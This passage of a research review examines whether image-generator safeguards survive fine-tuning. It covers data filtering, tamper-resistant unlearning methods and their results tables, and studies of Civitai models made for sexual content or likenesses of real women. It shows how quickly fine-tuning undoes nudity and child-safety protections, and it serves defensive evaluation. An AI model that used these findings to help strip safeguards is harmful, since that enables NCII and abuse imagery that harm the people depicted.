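| Filtered model | Attempts, smaller dataset | Attempts, larger dataset | Apparent age, smaller dataset | Apparent age, larger dataset |
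|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 12 | 9 | +7.9 years | +7.3 years |
| Prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 | +6.5 years | +6.6 years |
| After fine-tuning, handwritten prompts | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | +2.6 years | +3.3 years |

Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but a dozen attempts take only minutes. It affected age more, since many of the people in the filtered models' pictures looked like teenagers. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed almost all of the extra difficulty and more than half of the age difference. The fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the original number of pictures and took well under an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

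The team also trained models to depict a particular child actor, using publicly available pictures. Filtering did not significantly affect whether the models could then show that child wearing glasses. The test was small, with ten pictures for each child and model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to models on a company's own servers and none to open-weight models. "None" slightly overstates the result of the main experiment, because some of the age difference survived fine-tuning. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to actual abuse material, since the stand-in mostly involves faces and the team acknowledges that CSAM is more complex. But the models tested were small, and the researchers expect filtering to work less well at commercial scale, where filters miss more pictures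 of children and models are better at combining concepts.

Filtering also had side effects on harmless pictures. On the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds with people in them show children. When asked for a mother, the filtered models drew older women, and on the larger dataset their pictures of women looked more like paintings or other stylised images. A more precise detector fixed some of these problems on the larger dataset but caused new ones on the smaller one. The usual score for overall picture quality mostly did not change significantly, so a developer who relied on it alone would probably miss these side effects.

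### Teaching a model something it has never seen

The filter in those experiments missed some pictures, and the fine-tuned models may have built on them. To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certainly absent from the training data. They chose Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained.

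The original model couldn't draw Sprigatito, even from 20 detailed descriptions. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated images showed it wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped. But with a scrambled name and some additional training, 85 of 100 images still showed the character wearing glasses.

This test shows that even perfect filtering doesn't stop a model from learning the missing concept later, or from combining it with others. The test used a single cartoon character, and one team member judged the images. The model could also already generate cats and cartoons, so it had less to learn than with an unfamiliar character. But a model trained without nudity would have a similar advantage, because it could still generate people, skin and swimwear.

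Creţu and colleagues propose a demanding standard for open-weight models: adapting one for abuse should take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. Early versions of Stable Diffusion took tens of thousands of hours of graphics-card time to train, while common adaptation methods take less than one hour, so filtering falls short of the standard by a factor of more than 10,000.

These experiments didn't compare filtering with erasure on the same model, so they can't show which takes more work to undo. Someone who wants to reverse either one can do so quickly. Liu and Zhang restored erased objects in under seven minutes, and undoing the filtering also took well under an hour.

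The more important difference is probably the kind of pictures that fine-tuning requires. An erased concept can return after training on pictures that don't show it, as 100 erased celebrities did after training on ten others. A concept that was truly absent from the training data has to be learned from new examples. Filtering should therefore be most useful for ordinary customers, such as someone who fine-tunes a model on beach photographs and doesn't want nudity. It is a weak obstacle to someone who wants nudity, because examples are plentiful.

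### What developers of current models report

Black Forest Labs seems to have broadened its filtering over time. For FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], an earlier open-weight model for editing pictures, the company reported removing sexual content from the initial training data, and known CSAM from the data for later training stages. For FLUX.2 [dev], it reports removing both before the initial training.

Black Forest Labs' statements about newer models are less specific. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) mentions steps to filter out harmful and illegal content, and its summary of the training data for FLUX 3 (2026) mentions safety filtering before training. The October announcement of FLUX 3 Image Klein, reprinted in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), describes filters that limit exposure to harmful content, followed by safety training. The announcement doesn't give the number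 of pictures the filters removed or missed.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* also lists filtering as a step in preparing the training data, but presents this preparation mainly as a way to make the model better at rendering text in pictures.

Outside testing has focused on the finished FLUX models. Cinder tried the same kinds of prompts on the FLUX.2 models and on rival open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Black Forest Labs reports that its own models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities. Cinder also tested FLUX 3 Image Klein before its release and found substantially fewer vulnerabilities than in other popular open-weight models, though the announcement gives no figures. Black Forest Labs commissioned and published these comparisons itself, so they call for some caution.

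The FLUX.2 results also give a rough idea of how little the data filter achieved alone. Since safety training removed 77 to 98% of the vulnerabilities, the earlier checkpoints, which had already been trained on filtered data, must have had about 4 to 50 times as many as the finished models. Cinder didn't test fine-tuning, but fine-tuning that undid only the safety training could bring the number back to that level, even if the user added no sexual pictures. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* describes the model as ideal for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

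## Training methods meant to resist fine-tuning

Neither concept erasure nor data filtering reliably survives later training, so researchers have tried to build resistance into the safety training itself. This tamper-resistant training works fairly well when users fine-tune a model on harmless pictures and don't want nudity. The best methods keep the rate of sexual images low after a few hundred steps of this fine-tuning. They do much less against users who deliberately train the model on explicit pictures, and researchers have tested only some of the methods this way.

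### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Ordinary erasure is based only on the model's current weights. Most tamper-resistant methods also simulate fine-tuning during training. They copy the model, fine-tune the copy for a few steps and measure how well it can draw the unwanted content. They then adjust the original weights so that the next fine-tuned copy will draw that content less well.

*IMMA* (2023), an early example, calls this approach immunisation. It solves two nested optimisation problems. The inner one simulates a user fine-tuning the model, and the outer one adjusts the starting weights to make that fine-tuning work poorly. The method is meant to stop a determined user from restoring an erased concept or teaching the model new content without permission.

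ResAlign is a more elaborate version, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*. It is mainly meant to protect careless users. Its training minimises

L = H(θ) + α·R(θ) + β·[H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and θ_FT for the weights after simulated fine-tuning.
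- H measures harm. It is the ordinary training error on sexual pictures with a minus sign, so minimising it makes the model worse at drawing them.
- R measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from those of the original model.
- The bracket is the harm that fine-tuning brings back.
- α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary erasure, while at β = 1 the two H(θ) terms cancel and only the harm after fine-tuning counts. β = 1 worked badly in tests. After harmless fine-tuning on one dataset, 16% of test images were sexual, compared with less than 2% at β = 0.9.

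### How the Moreau envelope makes the gradient affordable

To reduce the harm after fine-tuning, the training program has to calculate how a small change in the starting weights would affect the fine-tuned model. The direct way is to trace the change through every step of fine-tuning, but this requires storing each intermediate version of the model and calculating how the loss curves at each one, which takes too much memory for a large network.

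Li and colleagues avoid this by treating the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a single problem:

θ_FT = the θ′ that minimises F(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / (2γ)

F is the user's training loss, and the second term penalises distance from the starting weights. The minimum of this sum, as a function of θ, is called a Moreau envelope. It suits fine-tuning because users normally start from a good model and take few steps, so the weights stay close to their starting values. The number γ sets how far they may move, and ResAlign uses γ = 1.

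At the solution, the pull of the user's data exactly balances the pull back towards θ. Differentiating this balance gives an equation for the gradient x that the program needs:

(M + I/γ)·x = g/γ

Here g is the gradient of the harm at the fine-tuned weights, M is the matrix of second derivatives of F at the same point, and I is the identity matrix. The equation contains no terms for the intermediate steps.

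The earlier example with one weight w shows how this works. Erasure had moved w from 1 to −1, and a user then trained on beach photographs with the loss (0.5·w − 0.5)². With γ = 1, the formula puts the fine-tuned weight at

w_FT = (w + 0.5) / 1.5

If w starts at −1, it ends at −0.33, which undoes a third of the change made by erasure. To end at −1, it has to start at −2. Changing the starting value by 1 changes the final value by 1/1.5, or 0.67, so x is 0.67·g. With only one weight, the training can only overshoot. A real model has many weights, so the training can also search for a combination in which harmless fine-tuning hardly affects nudity.

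For a real model, M is far too large to write down. ResAlign starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with g − M·x, which needs only the product of M with a vector. In the example M is 0.5, and five rounds give 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.69 times g. The last is close to the exact answer, 0.67 times g. ResAlign also stops after five rounds. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way takes about an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

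### Varying the simulated user

Because a developer can't know which data or settings a user will choose, ResAlign draws a new combination for each simulated fine-tuning run. It varies the pictures, the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps (5 to 30) and the method (full fine-tuning or LoRA). The pictures come from both ordinary and sexual prompts, so some runs imitate a hostile user.

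This variation mattered more than the mathematics of the gradient. Li and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and measured what share of the model's images were sexual after harmless fine-tuning.

| Version of the training | Sexual images after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No simulated fine-tuning | 22.7% |
| Simulated fine-tuning with fixed data and settings | 18.3% |
| Varied data | 3.2% |
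| Varied data and varied settings | 1.9% |

Varying the data accounts for about 15 of the 21 points, although that share might have been different if the team had added the method's parts in another order. Rehearsing only one kind of fine-tuning also makes a model resistant mainly to that kind. When the rehearsals used only LoRA, the rate was 4.5% after LoRA fine-tuning but 9.6% after full fine-tuning.

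### ResAlign's results with harmless pictures

The main comparison fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on pictures of people and artistic styles from DreamBench++ and on pictures from DiffusionDB, which people had made with Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often NudeNet found sexual content in images generated from the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
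|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 36.0% | not reported | not reported |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| Receler | 6.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| Meta-unlearning | not reported | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | not reported | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

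ResAlign had the lowest rate at every stage. AdvUnlearn, which is designed to resist hostile prompts, started almost as low but lost most of its protection after training on DiffusionDB. LCFDSD, an earlier method, was meant to resist fine-tuning on explicit pictures by widening the difference between how the model represents clean and harmful pictures. It did no better than ESD here and badly damaged the quality of ordinary pictures.

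ResAlign's advantage over the other methods depends on the test. On another set of 200 prompts with a different classifier, 5.5% of ResAlign's images were unsafe after training on DiffusionDB, compared with 8.2% for ESD, and both had started at 1% or less.

The fine-tuning was also brief. It showed the model 200 pictures, one at a time, whereas the full Pokémon experiment by Kim and colleagues presented pictures 20,000 times. ResAlign's rate stayed low when Li and colleagues extended the training to 500 steps, still far fewer presentations than in the Pokémon experiment.

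The protection also held under other kinds of fine-tuning, including some that the rehearsals didn't cover. The rate was 0.5% or lower after the model was fine-tuned on a particular dog, an artistic style, Pokémon pictures or a person's face. After LoRA training on the two main collections, 3.1% to 8.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two community fine-tunes were sexual. The treated model learned new subjects about as well as the original did, so the resistance didn't come from blocking all fine-tuning.

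ResAlign trains the model to draw sexual pictures badly, so prompts for these or related subjects can produce distorted, mosaic-like images. A developer can get safe, coherent pictures by combining the method with ESD's training target. With that version the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% or 11.8% afterwards, so part of ResAlign's strong result comes from its harsher erasure.

### Does a flatter loss explain the result?

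Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary erasure leaves a model at a point where small changes to the weights greatly increase harm, while ResAlign finds a flatter region. If fine-tuning moved the weights a short distance in a random direction, the expected rise in harm would be approximately

σ²/(2d) · Tr(∇²H)

where σ is the distance, d is the number of weights and the trace Tr adds up the curvature of H in every direction. Reducing the returning harm would then amount to reducing this curvature.

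The analysis is weakest in assuming a random direction. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning seemed to learn the reverse of the safety change, which is a very specific direction. A low trace doesn't guarantee flatness in that direction, because large positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the sum. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rehearsals cover the directions fine-tuning actually takes. They present the analysis as a rough explanation, and their experiments are better evidence that the method works.

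### Tests with explicit pictures

ResAlign loses much of its protection when a user trains it on sexual images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on explicit pictures while adding a term that pushed the weights away from the protected region. Its rate of sexual images rose from 0.1% to 24%, about two thirds of the original model's 36%. They report that the added term made little difference, so ordinary training on the same pictures must weaken the protection about as much.

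They also mixed explicit pictures into the two harmless collections. Once explicit pictures made up a fifth of the data, most other methods came close to the unprotected model's rate, while ResAlign's stayed clearly lower. In another test, they moved gradually from harmless to explicit pictures to see whether the early stages would prepare the model to relearn nudity. The rate didn't rise much until the last stage, which used the full explicit collection.

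Li and colleagues think perfect resistance to harmful data is very difficult, if not impossible, because a user can teach the model the erased content as if it were new. The experiment in which Creţu and colleagues taught a model an unfamiliar cartoon character supports this view, because even a model that had truly forgotten nudity could relearn it the same way.

Meta-unlearning is meant to hinder this relearning. Gao, Pang and colleagues designed it in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) to resist a determined user who has pictures of the erased concept. It adds two aims to an existing erasure method: after simulated training on explicit pictures, the model should still draw them badly, and it should also have become worse at related harmless content.

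For one small simulated step of size τ, the added loss is approximately

−E(explicit) + τ·‖g_e‖² + τζ·(g_e · g_h)

E(explicit) is the training error on explicit pictures, g_e is its gradient, g_h is the gradient of the error on harmless pictures, and ζ sets the weight of the last term. Making ‖g_e‖ small slows down relearning. Making g_e · g_h negative means that a step that improves explicit pictures makes harmless ones worse, which Gao and colleagues call self-destruction. For example, if g_e = (1, 0) and g_h = (−1, 1), a small step along −g_e reduces the error on explicit pictures but increases it on harmless ones.

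Meta-unlearning was tested by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 for up to 300 steps on clean or explicit pictures made with FLUX.1. The table shows the share of nude images after 300 steps for four erasure methods, with and without meta-unlearning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After clean pictures | After explicit pictures, several prompts | After explicit pictures, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
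| ESD | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 53.5% |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0% | 4.2% | 26.1% | 38.0% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0% | 7.7% | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 57.7% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% | 43.0% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Meta-unlearning lowered the share of nude images in every case, and it worked well when the fine-tuning pictures were clean. After fine-tuning on explicit pictures, however, between 13% and 49% of the generated images were nude. The percentages are all consistent with 142 test images, so a gap as small as that between 54.2% and 48.6% could be due to chance.

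Meta-unlearning appears mostly to delay the effect of fine-tuning. For a version of ESD that changes the whole denoiser, 50 steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures raised the rate to 32% without meta-unlearning and to only 2% with it. But after 200 steps, the rate with meta-unlearning had reached 38%. At one step per second, the extra 150 steps would take two and a half minutes.

Self-destruction also seems to be partly temporary, since further training repaired some of the damage in one example. After one step of training on explicit pictures, a UCE model with meta-unlearning produced an image with no human features for the word "woman". Its images of women improved over the next 11 steps, although their quality remained fairly low.

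Gao and colleagues stopped their fine-tuning tests at 300 steps, and Li and colleagues usually stopped theirs at 200. Even though these tests used only minutes of training, a large share of the unwanted content came back, so the methods fall far short of the standard that Creţu and colleagues propose for open-weight models.

### Modular LoRA

Kim and colleagues took a simpler approach. Since fine-tuning seemed to reverse whatever safety training was attached to the model, their method, Modular LoRA, keeps the two apart:

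1. The developer stores the safety training in a separate LoRA, S, and leaves the original weights W unchanged.
2. The user detaches S and trains a new LoRA, F, on the original model.
3. The user attaches both, so that the final weights are W + S + F.

In the one-weight example, fine-tuning has nothing to correct while the safety LoRA is detached. When the user reattaches the LoRA, w returns to −1.

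The separation worked well in practice. The table compares the share of images with exposed body parts with the separation and under ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, in which the safety LoRA stays attached.

| Erasure and fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After anime illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, ordinary LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
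| SDD, ordinary LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

With SDD, the final models produced less nudity than before fine-tuning. Modular LoRA was less successful with a broader range of harmful content. A classifier flagged 52.3% of images from a Modular LoRA model fine-tuned on anime illustrations as inappropriate, compared with 69.4% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The rate was already 41.4% before fine-tuning.

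Kim and colleagues intend the method for companies that fine-tune models for customers without giving them the weights, and for well-meaning people who don't know that fine-tuning can weaken safety. The companies can always reattach the safety LoRA themselves. When people fine-tune a model on their own, the method works only if they cooperate, because anyone who has the files can leave the LoRA off.

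For open-weight models, the design even makes the safety training easier to remove, because the developer has to provide the unprotected model. Liu and colleagues instead recommended merging AlignGuard's safety LoRA into the weights before release. A developer therefore has to choose between a detachable design, which protects careless users, and a merged one, which slows down determined users.

### SHACE

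Another way to protect careless users is to control which parts of the model store the safety training. *Erased but Recoverable* proposes SHACE, a method that leaves some attention heads untouched during erasure. Attention heads are small units inside the denoiser, and the ones SHACE selects connect the picture to the words of the prompt.

To choose them, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects such as dogs, backpacks and flowers. They used three common methods: LoRA, DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few photographs, and Custom Diffusion, which does so with smaller, more local changes. They then measured how much each head's output changed. Let U₀ contain the r main directions of the output before fine-tuning and U those afterwards. The similarity is

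‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

The first measure is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. The second tracks the strength of the output. SHACE picks the 30 heads that are most stable on both measures and freezes them while the rest of the model learns to suppress the concept.

The reasoning is that fine-tuning tends to preserve these stable heads and keep using them. When the researchers fine-tuned models treated with other erasure methods, the stable heads' outputs stayed closer to those of the original, unprotected model than other heads' outputs did. Safety training stored in the stable heads might therefore be easier to lose.

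In the nudity tests, the researchers erased the concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four photographs to generate a particular dog. Each table cell gives the failure rate with ordinary test prompts first, then the rate with prompts optimised to bring the concept back.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
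|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% / 76% | 50% / 91% | 57% / 87% | 34% / 76% |
| UCE | 28% / 86% | 54% / 89% | 53% / 90% | 58% / 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% / 12% | 30% / 77% | 25% / 77% | 17% / 54% |
| ResAlign | 12% / 38% | 14% / 38% | 14% / 40% | 12% / 40% |
| SHACE | 2% / 14% | 6% / 26% | 4% / 26% | 2% / 32% |

These rates overstate nudity because the detector also counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as failures, but they are still useful for comparing methods. Co-Erasing, which learns from both example pictures and text, suppressed nudity just as well as SHACE at first but lost far more of that protection.

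SHACE had the lowest failure rates after fine-tuning because its erasure was stronger before fine-tuning, not because it was more stable than ResAlign. With the optimised prompts, fine-tuning raised SHACE's failure rate by 12 to 18 points and ResAlign's by no more than two.

The main tests used the same procedure to erase guns. SHACE's failure rate with ordinary prompts was 0% before fine-tuning, 6% after 200 steps of DreamBooth, and 8% after 600 steps. With two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads, its failure rate was 4%, compared with 12% and 14% for ResAlign.

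A further test on guns casts doubt on the explanation. It compared SHACE with versions that protected no heads, 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones.

| Heads left unchanged | Ordinary prompts, before and after DreamBooth | Optimised prompts, before and after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
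| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

Leaving heads unchanged clearly helped, but with ordinary prompts it hardly mattered which ones, since even the least stable worked as well as the most stable. With optimised prompts, leaving the most stable heads unchanged gave better results, but mainly because the model started from a lower rate. All these percentages are multiples of two, which would fit 50 test images, so a two-point difference may be a single image.

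SHACE is designed for users whose data has nothing to do with the erased concept. The researchers acknowledge that neither their method nor other erasure methods can guarantee resistance to someone who trains directly on that concept.

### Projected gradient unlearning

Projected gradient unlearning also restricts where safety training can change a model, but it works with directions instead of whole heads. Aladawi and colleagues apply it to a model that already has a concept erased. They run the model on prompts for harmless things that look similar and record the inputs to each layer. From these they calculate the main directions and a matrix P that projects onto them. They then continue the safety training for 100 steps, correcting each update G:

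G′ = G − G·P

If an update is (3, 4) and P picks out the first direction, the corrected update is (0, 4). The layer's response to inputs along the first direction therefore stays the same, and safety training can change the layer only along the remaining directions.

The results varied with the concept and the erasure method. All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a concept counted as returned only if a classifier found it in at least 30% of images. After erasure with ESD-u, Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth of ten checkpoints, and recognition peaked at 71%. With the added protection, the peak was 28.6%. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection, although 28.6% is just below their threshold. For golf balls, the peak fell from 75% to 40%. The protection didn't delay the return of golf balls after erasure with ESD-x.

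Aladawi and colleagues also compared projected gradient unlearning with meta-unlearning on the same ESD-u models. Meta-unlearning kept golf balls below the threshold, with a peak of 22.5%, but Van Gogh's style returned at the seventh checkpoint. They suggest that style is spread across many parts of the network, so a method that covers many directions is better at preventing its return, while an object can return in fewer ways, which a simulated attack can anticipate. The comparison covered only one style and one object, so this is only a hypothesis. Projected gradient unlearning takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for meta-unlearning.

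The claim that later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure" goes too far. The projection restricts only the developer's updates, so a user who downloads the model can still change the weights in any direction. The golf-ball results confirm that the erasure can still fail. The fine-tuning pictures in these tests showed concepts other than the erased one, as a careless user's might, and none of the tests involved nudity.

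### Tests by other researchers

Nearly all the favourable results come from the teams that developed the methods. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced both an attack, DiMRA, and a defence, DiMUM. DiMRA reversed leading erasure methods that rely on fine-tuning, while DiMUM resisted it better. Such a test can show that a defence works against one known attack, but not that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

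Research on language models shows that these evaluations can be misleading. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, which also trains a model against simulated attacks. They reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could make the protection fail.

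For image models, the closest thing to independent evidence is testing by rival teams. The SHACE researchers had an interest in outperforming ResAlign, yet they found that its failure rate on nudity hardly rose after fine-tuning on a few dog photographs. This supports the claim that ResAlign resists harmless fine-tuning, though the test was mild. The results for meta-unlearning are more mixed. Li and colleagues found sexual content in 11% to 15% of its images after harmless fine-tuning, whereas Gao and colleagues had measured nudity rates of 4% to 8% after fine-tuning on clean pictures. The two teams used different prompts and data, so the discrepancy doesn't show that either result is wrong.

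### Use in released models

It is unclear whether any major image model uses such a method. Black Forest Labs describes several rounds of safety training for FLUX.2 [dev], but not in enough detail to tell whether they included simulated fine-tuning. Li and colleagues have published ResAlign's code and trained models, so developers can try the method.

ResAlign may be difficult to scale up. Its memory use peaked at about 56 GB on Stable Diffusion 1.4, several times what ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of such a model needs, and FLUX.2 [dev] is a many times larger model. Published experiments have tested ResAlign and meta-unlearning on models no larger than SDXL, and SHACE and projected gradient unlearning only on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

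## What model-sharing sites show about community fine-tunes

Users of open image models have published tens of thousands of fine-tunes for sexual content, and tens of thousands that depict real people, mostly women. These fine-tunes are good evidence of what people want from fine-tuning, but weaker evidence of whether safety training survives it, because many popular base models had little safety training to remove.

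Nearly all of this evidence comes from metadata: the names, tags, descriptions and download counts published with each model. Most studies examine Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models.

### Safeguards, explicit content and likenesses

Researchers often group community fine-tunes together as "abusive" or "deepfake" models, but a fine-tune can change a model in three separate ways:

- Removing a safeguard lets the model produce content that its developer tried to prevent.
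- Adding explicit content teaches it to draw particular sexual acts, poses or anatomy.
- Adding a likeness teaches it to draw a particular real person.

A user can load a LoRA trained on ordinary portraits of an actress, which adds only her likeness, together with a LoRA for a sexual pose, which adds explicit content but nobody's likeness. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) pointed out that Civitai hosted many models of both kinds, so users could easily combine them to make NCII, although the site's rules forbade it. Counts of models that are openly both sexual and about a real person therefore understate what users can make.

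### Models of real people

The largest count comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025). The researchers used Civitai's API to collect every model that creators had tagged "celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs. An initial look at the tag suggested that almost all of these models were meant for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

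Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached nearly the same number by a different method. They collected metadata for 231,252 Civitai models up to 19 January 2025. Of these, 33,804 were adapters (LoRAs and similar add-ons) with the site's "person of interest" flag.

The finding that 96% of such models target women comes from a smaller sample, which Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a more general site for AI models, for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, and dropped those with few downloads. Of the remaining 15,349 models, 2,081 were for depicting an identifiable person, and in 96% of cases the name suggested a woman. Of the 100 most downloaded models with the celebrity tag, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group.

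Some of the people depicted are not famous. More than 1,000 of the celebrity models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to work out who the flagged models depicted, and identified 8,243 individuals after discarding uncertain cases. Actors were the most common group among both women and men, and adult performers came second among women. Their method recognises only people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or a former partner.

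Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 users who had shared at least one celebrity model. About half had uploaded only one, but one user had uploaded 975. Making such a model took minutes on consumer hardware.

The first celebrity model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, the month the site opened, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Much of this increase reflects the site's growth. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected 87,042 models published up to 15 December 2023, of which 13,516 were flagged as depicting real people. Thirteen months later, Wagner and Cetinic found 2.5 times as many flagged models in a collection 2.7 times as large, so the share had hardly changed, at about 15%.

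Hawkins and colleagues also noticed a jump in new celebrity models in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. They suggest FLUX.1 made likenesses easier to produce. The table shows their results for the sample they labelled by hand.

| Base model | Models examined | Depict a real person | Sexual, judging by name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7.3%) | 411 (3.7%) | 127 |
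| FLUX.1 | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 208 (4.8%) | 130 |

By December 2024, 44% of new FLUX.1 LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. The comparison with Stable Diffusion is rough because the sample includes only models whose names contain the base model's name. It covers about 7,000 of the more than 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion that Civitai hosted.

Only 257 of the 2,081 models of real people, or 12%, had names that suggested sexual content. The share of creators who intended their models for sexual content could be much higher. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but allowed models of real people, so creators had a reason not to mention sexual uses in their descriptions. About 15% of all the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but only 46 had the tag "nsfw". Some creators did mention in their descriptions that the training pictures were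 explicit.

### Models for sexual content

Wei and colleagues found Civitai's NSFW flag on 7,614 models, or 8.75% of their collection. The share rose to 17% when they used tags instead, because they also counted tags such as "sexy". Using tags also raised the share of real-person models from 15.5% to 23.5%, because they counted "realism" and "actress" as signs of a deepfake. Two studies of the same site can differ by about a factor of two just because they use different definitions.

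Sexual models attracted much more interest than models of real people:

| Civitai's flag | Average downloads | Average number of posted images |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 3,843 | 36 |
| Not NSFW | 1,156 | 24 |
| Real person | 582 | 11 |
| Not a real person | 1,539 | 28 |

Most models of real people seem to have had small audiences. But the last column counts only images that users posted on Civitai, which didn't allow sexual pictures of real people, so private use could be quite different.

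Many users made sexual images without a specialised model. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the NSFW images on Civitai came from models without the NSFW flag. In 42% of those cases, a text classifier rated the prompt as NSFW. Many general-purpose models can evidently draw nudity on request, so counting only openly sexual models understates how many can produce such images.

Wagner and Cetinic examined the ratings of 40.6 million images on the site and found that the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They appear to count any image rated above the mildest level as NSFW, so the share includes revealing clothing as well as pornography. Several of the 30 most downloaded adapters were for sexual anatomy or poses. One had a name that referred to undressing people and had 363,060 downloads.

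Some adapter files also contain their training captions. Wagner and Cetinic looked for these in the 40,000 most downloaded models and found at least one sexual term in about half of the models whose captions they could read. Captions are more direct evidence of added explicit content than promotional tags because they describe the training pictures. However, programs wrote many of the captions, and the most common of these programs use a vocabulary from an anime site that includes many sexual terms.

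Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted NSFW-tagged models on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion:

| Base model | NSFW-tagged models | NSFW-tagged models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 69 |

They see a strong association between the strict data filter in version 2 and less sexual use, but acknowledge that other factors may contribute. The ratios in the last column allow a more precise reading. Version 1 had about 200 times as many NSFW-tagged models as version 2, but also about 80 times as many other models, so most of the gap comes from version 2's general unpopularity. Relative to other fine-tunes, sexual ones were about 2.5 times as common for version 1 as for version 2. The filter may have caused some of the unpopularity, since it made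 version 2 worse at drawing people.

The widest and newest search is *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which covered eight model-sharing sites using 99 keywords drawn from the sites' own lists of prohibited or restricted uses. A language model then classified the results by their descriptions. By 31 May 2026, the search had found 23,947 models that their creators advertised for such uses. Human experts checked 500 models and put the classifier's accuracy at 90%.

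About 76% of the models were for sexual content, most commonly sexualised poses and camera angles. Of all the models, 40% were for explicit anatomy, fluids or fetishes. The most popular model had more than 19 million downloads.

Only 935 models, or 4%, were made to depict real people, far fewer than Hawkins and colleagues had found. One likely reason is Civitai's 2025 ban on such models. A search for keywords such as "nudify" would also miss a model whose description contains only a person's name. At least 16 models depicted online content creators, and the models' descriptions said the training pictures came from those people's social media accounts.

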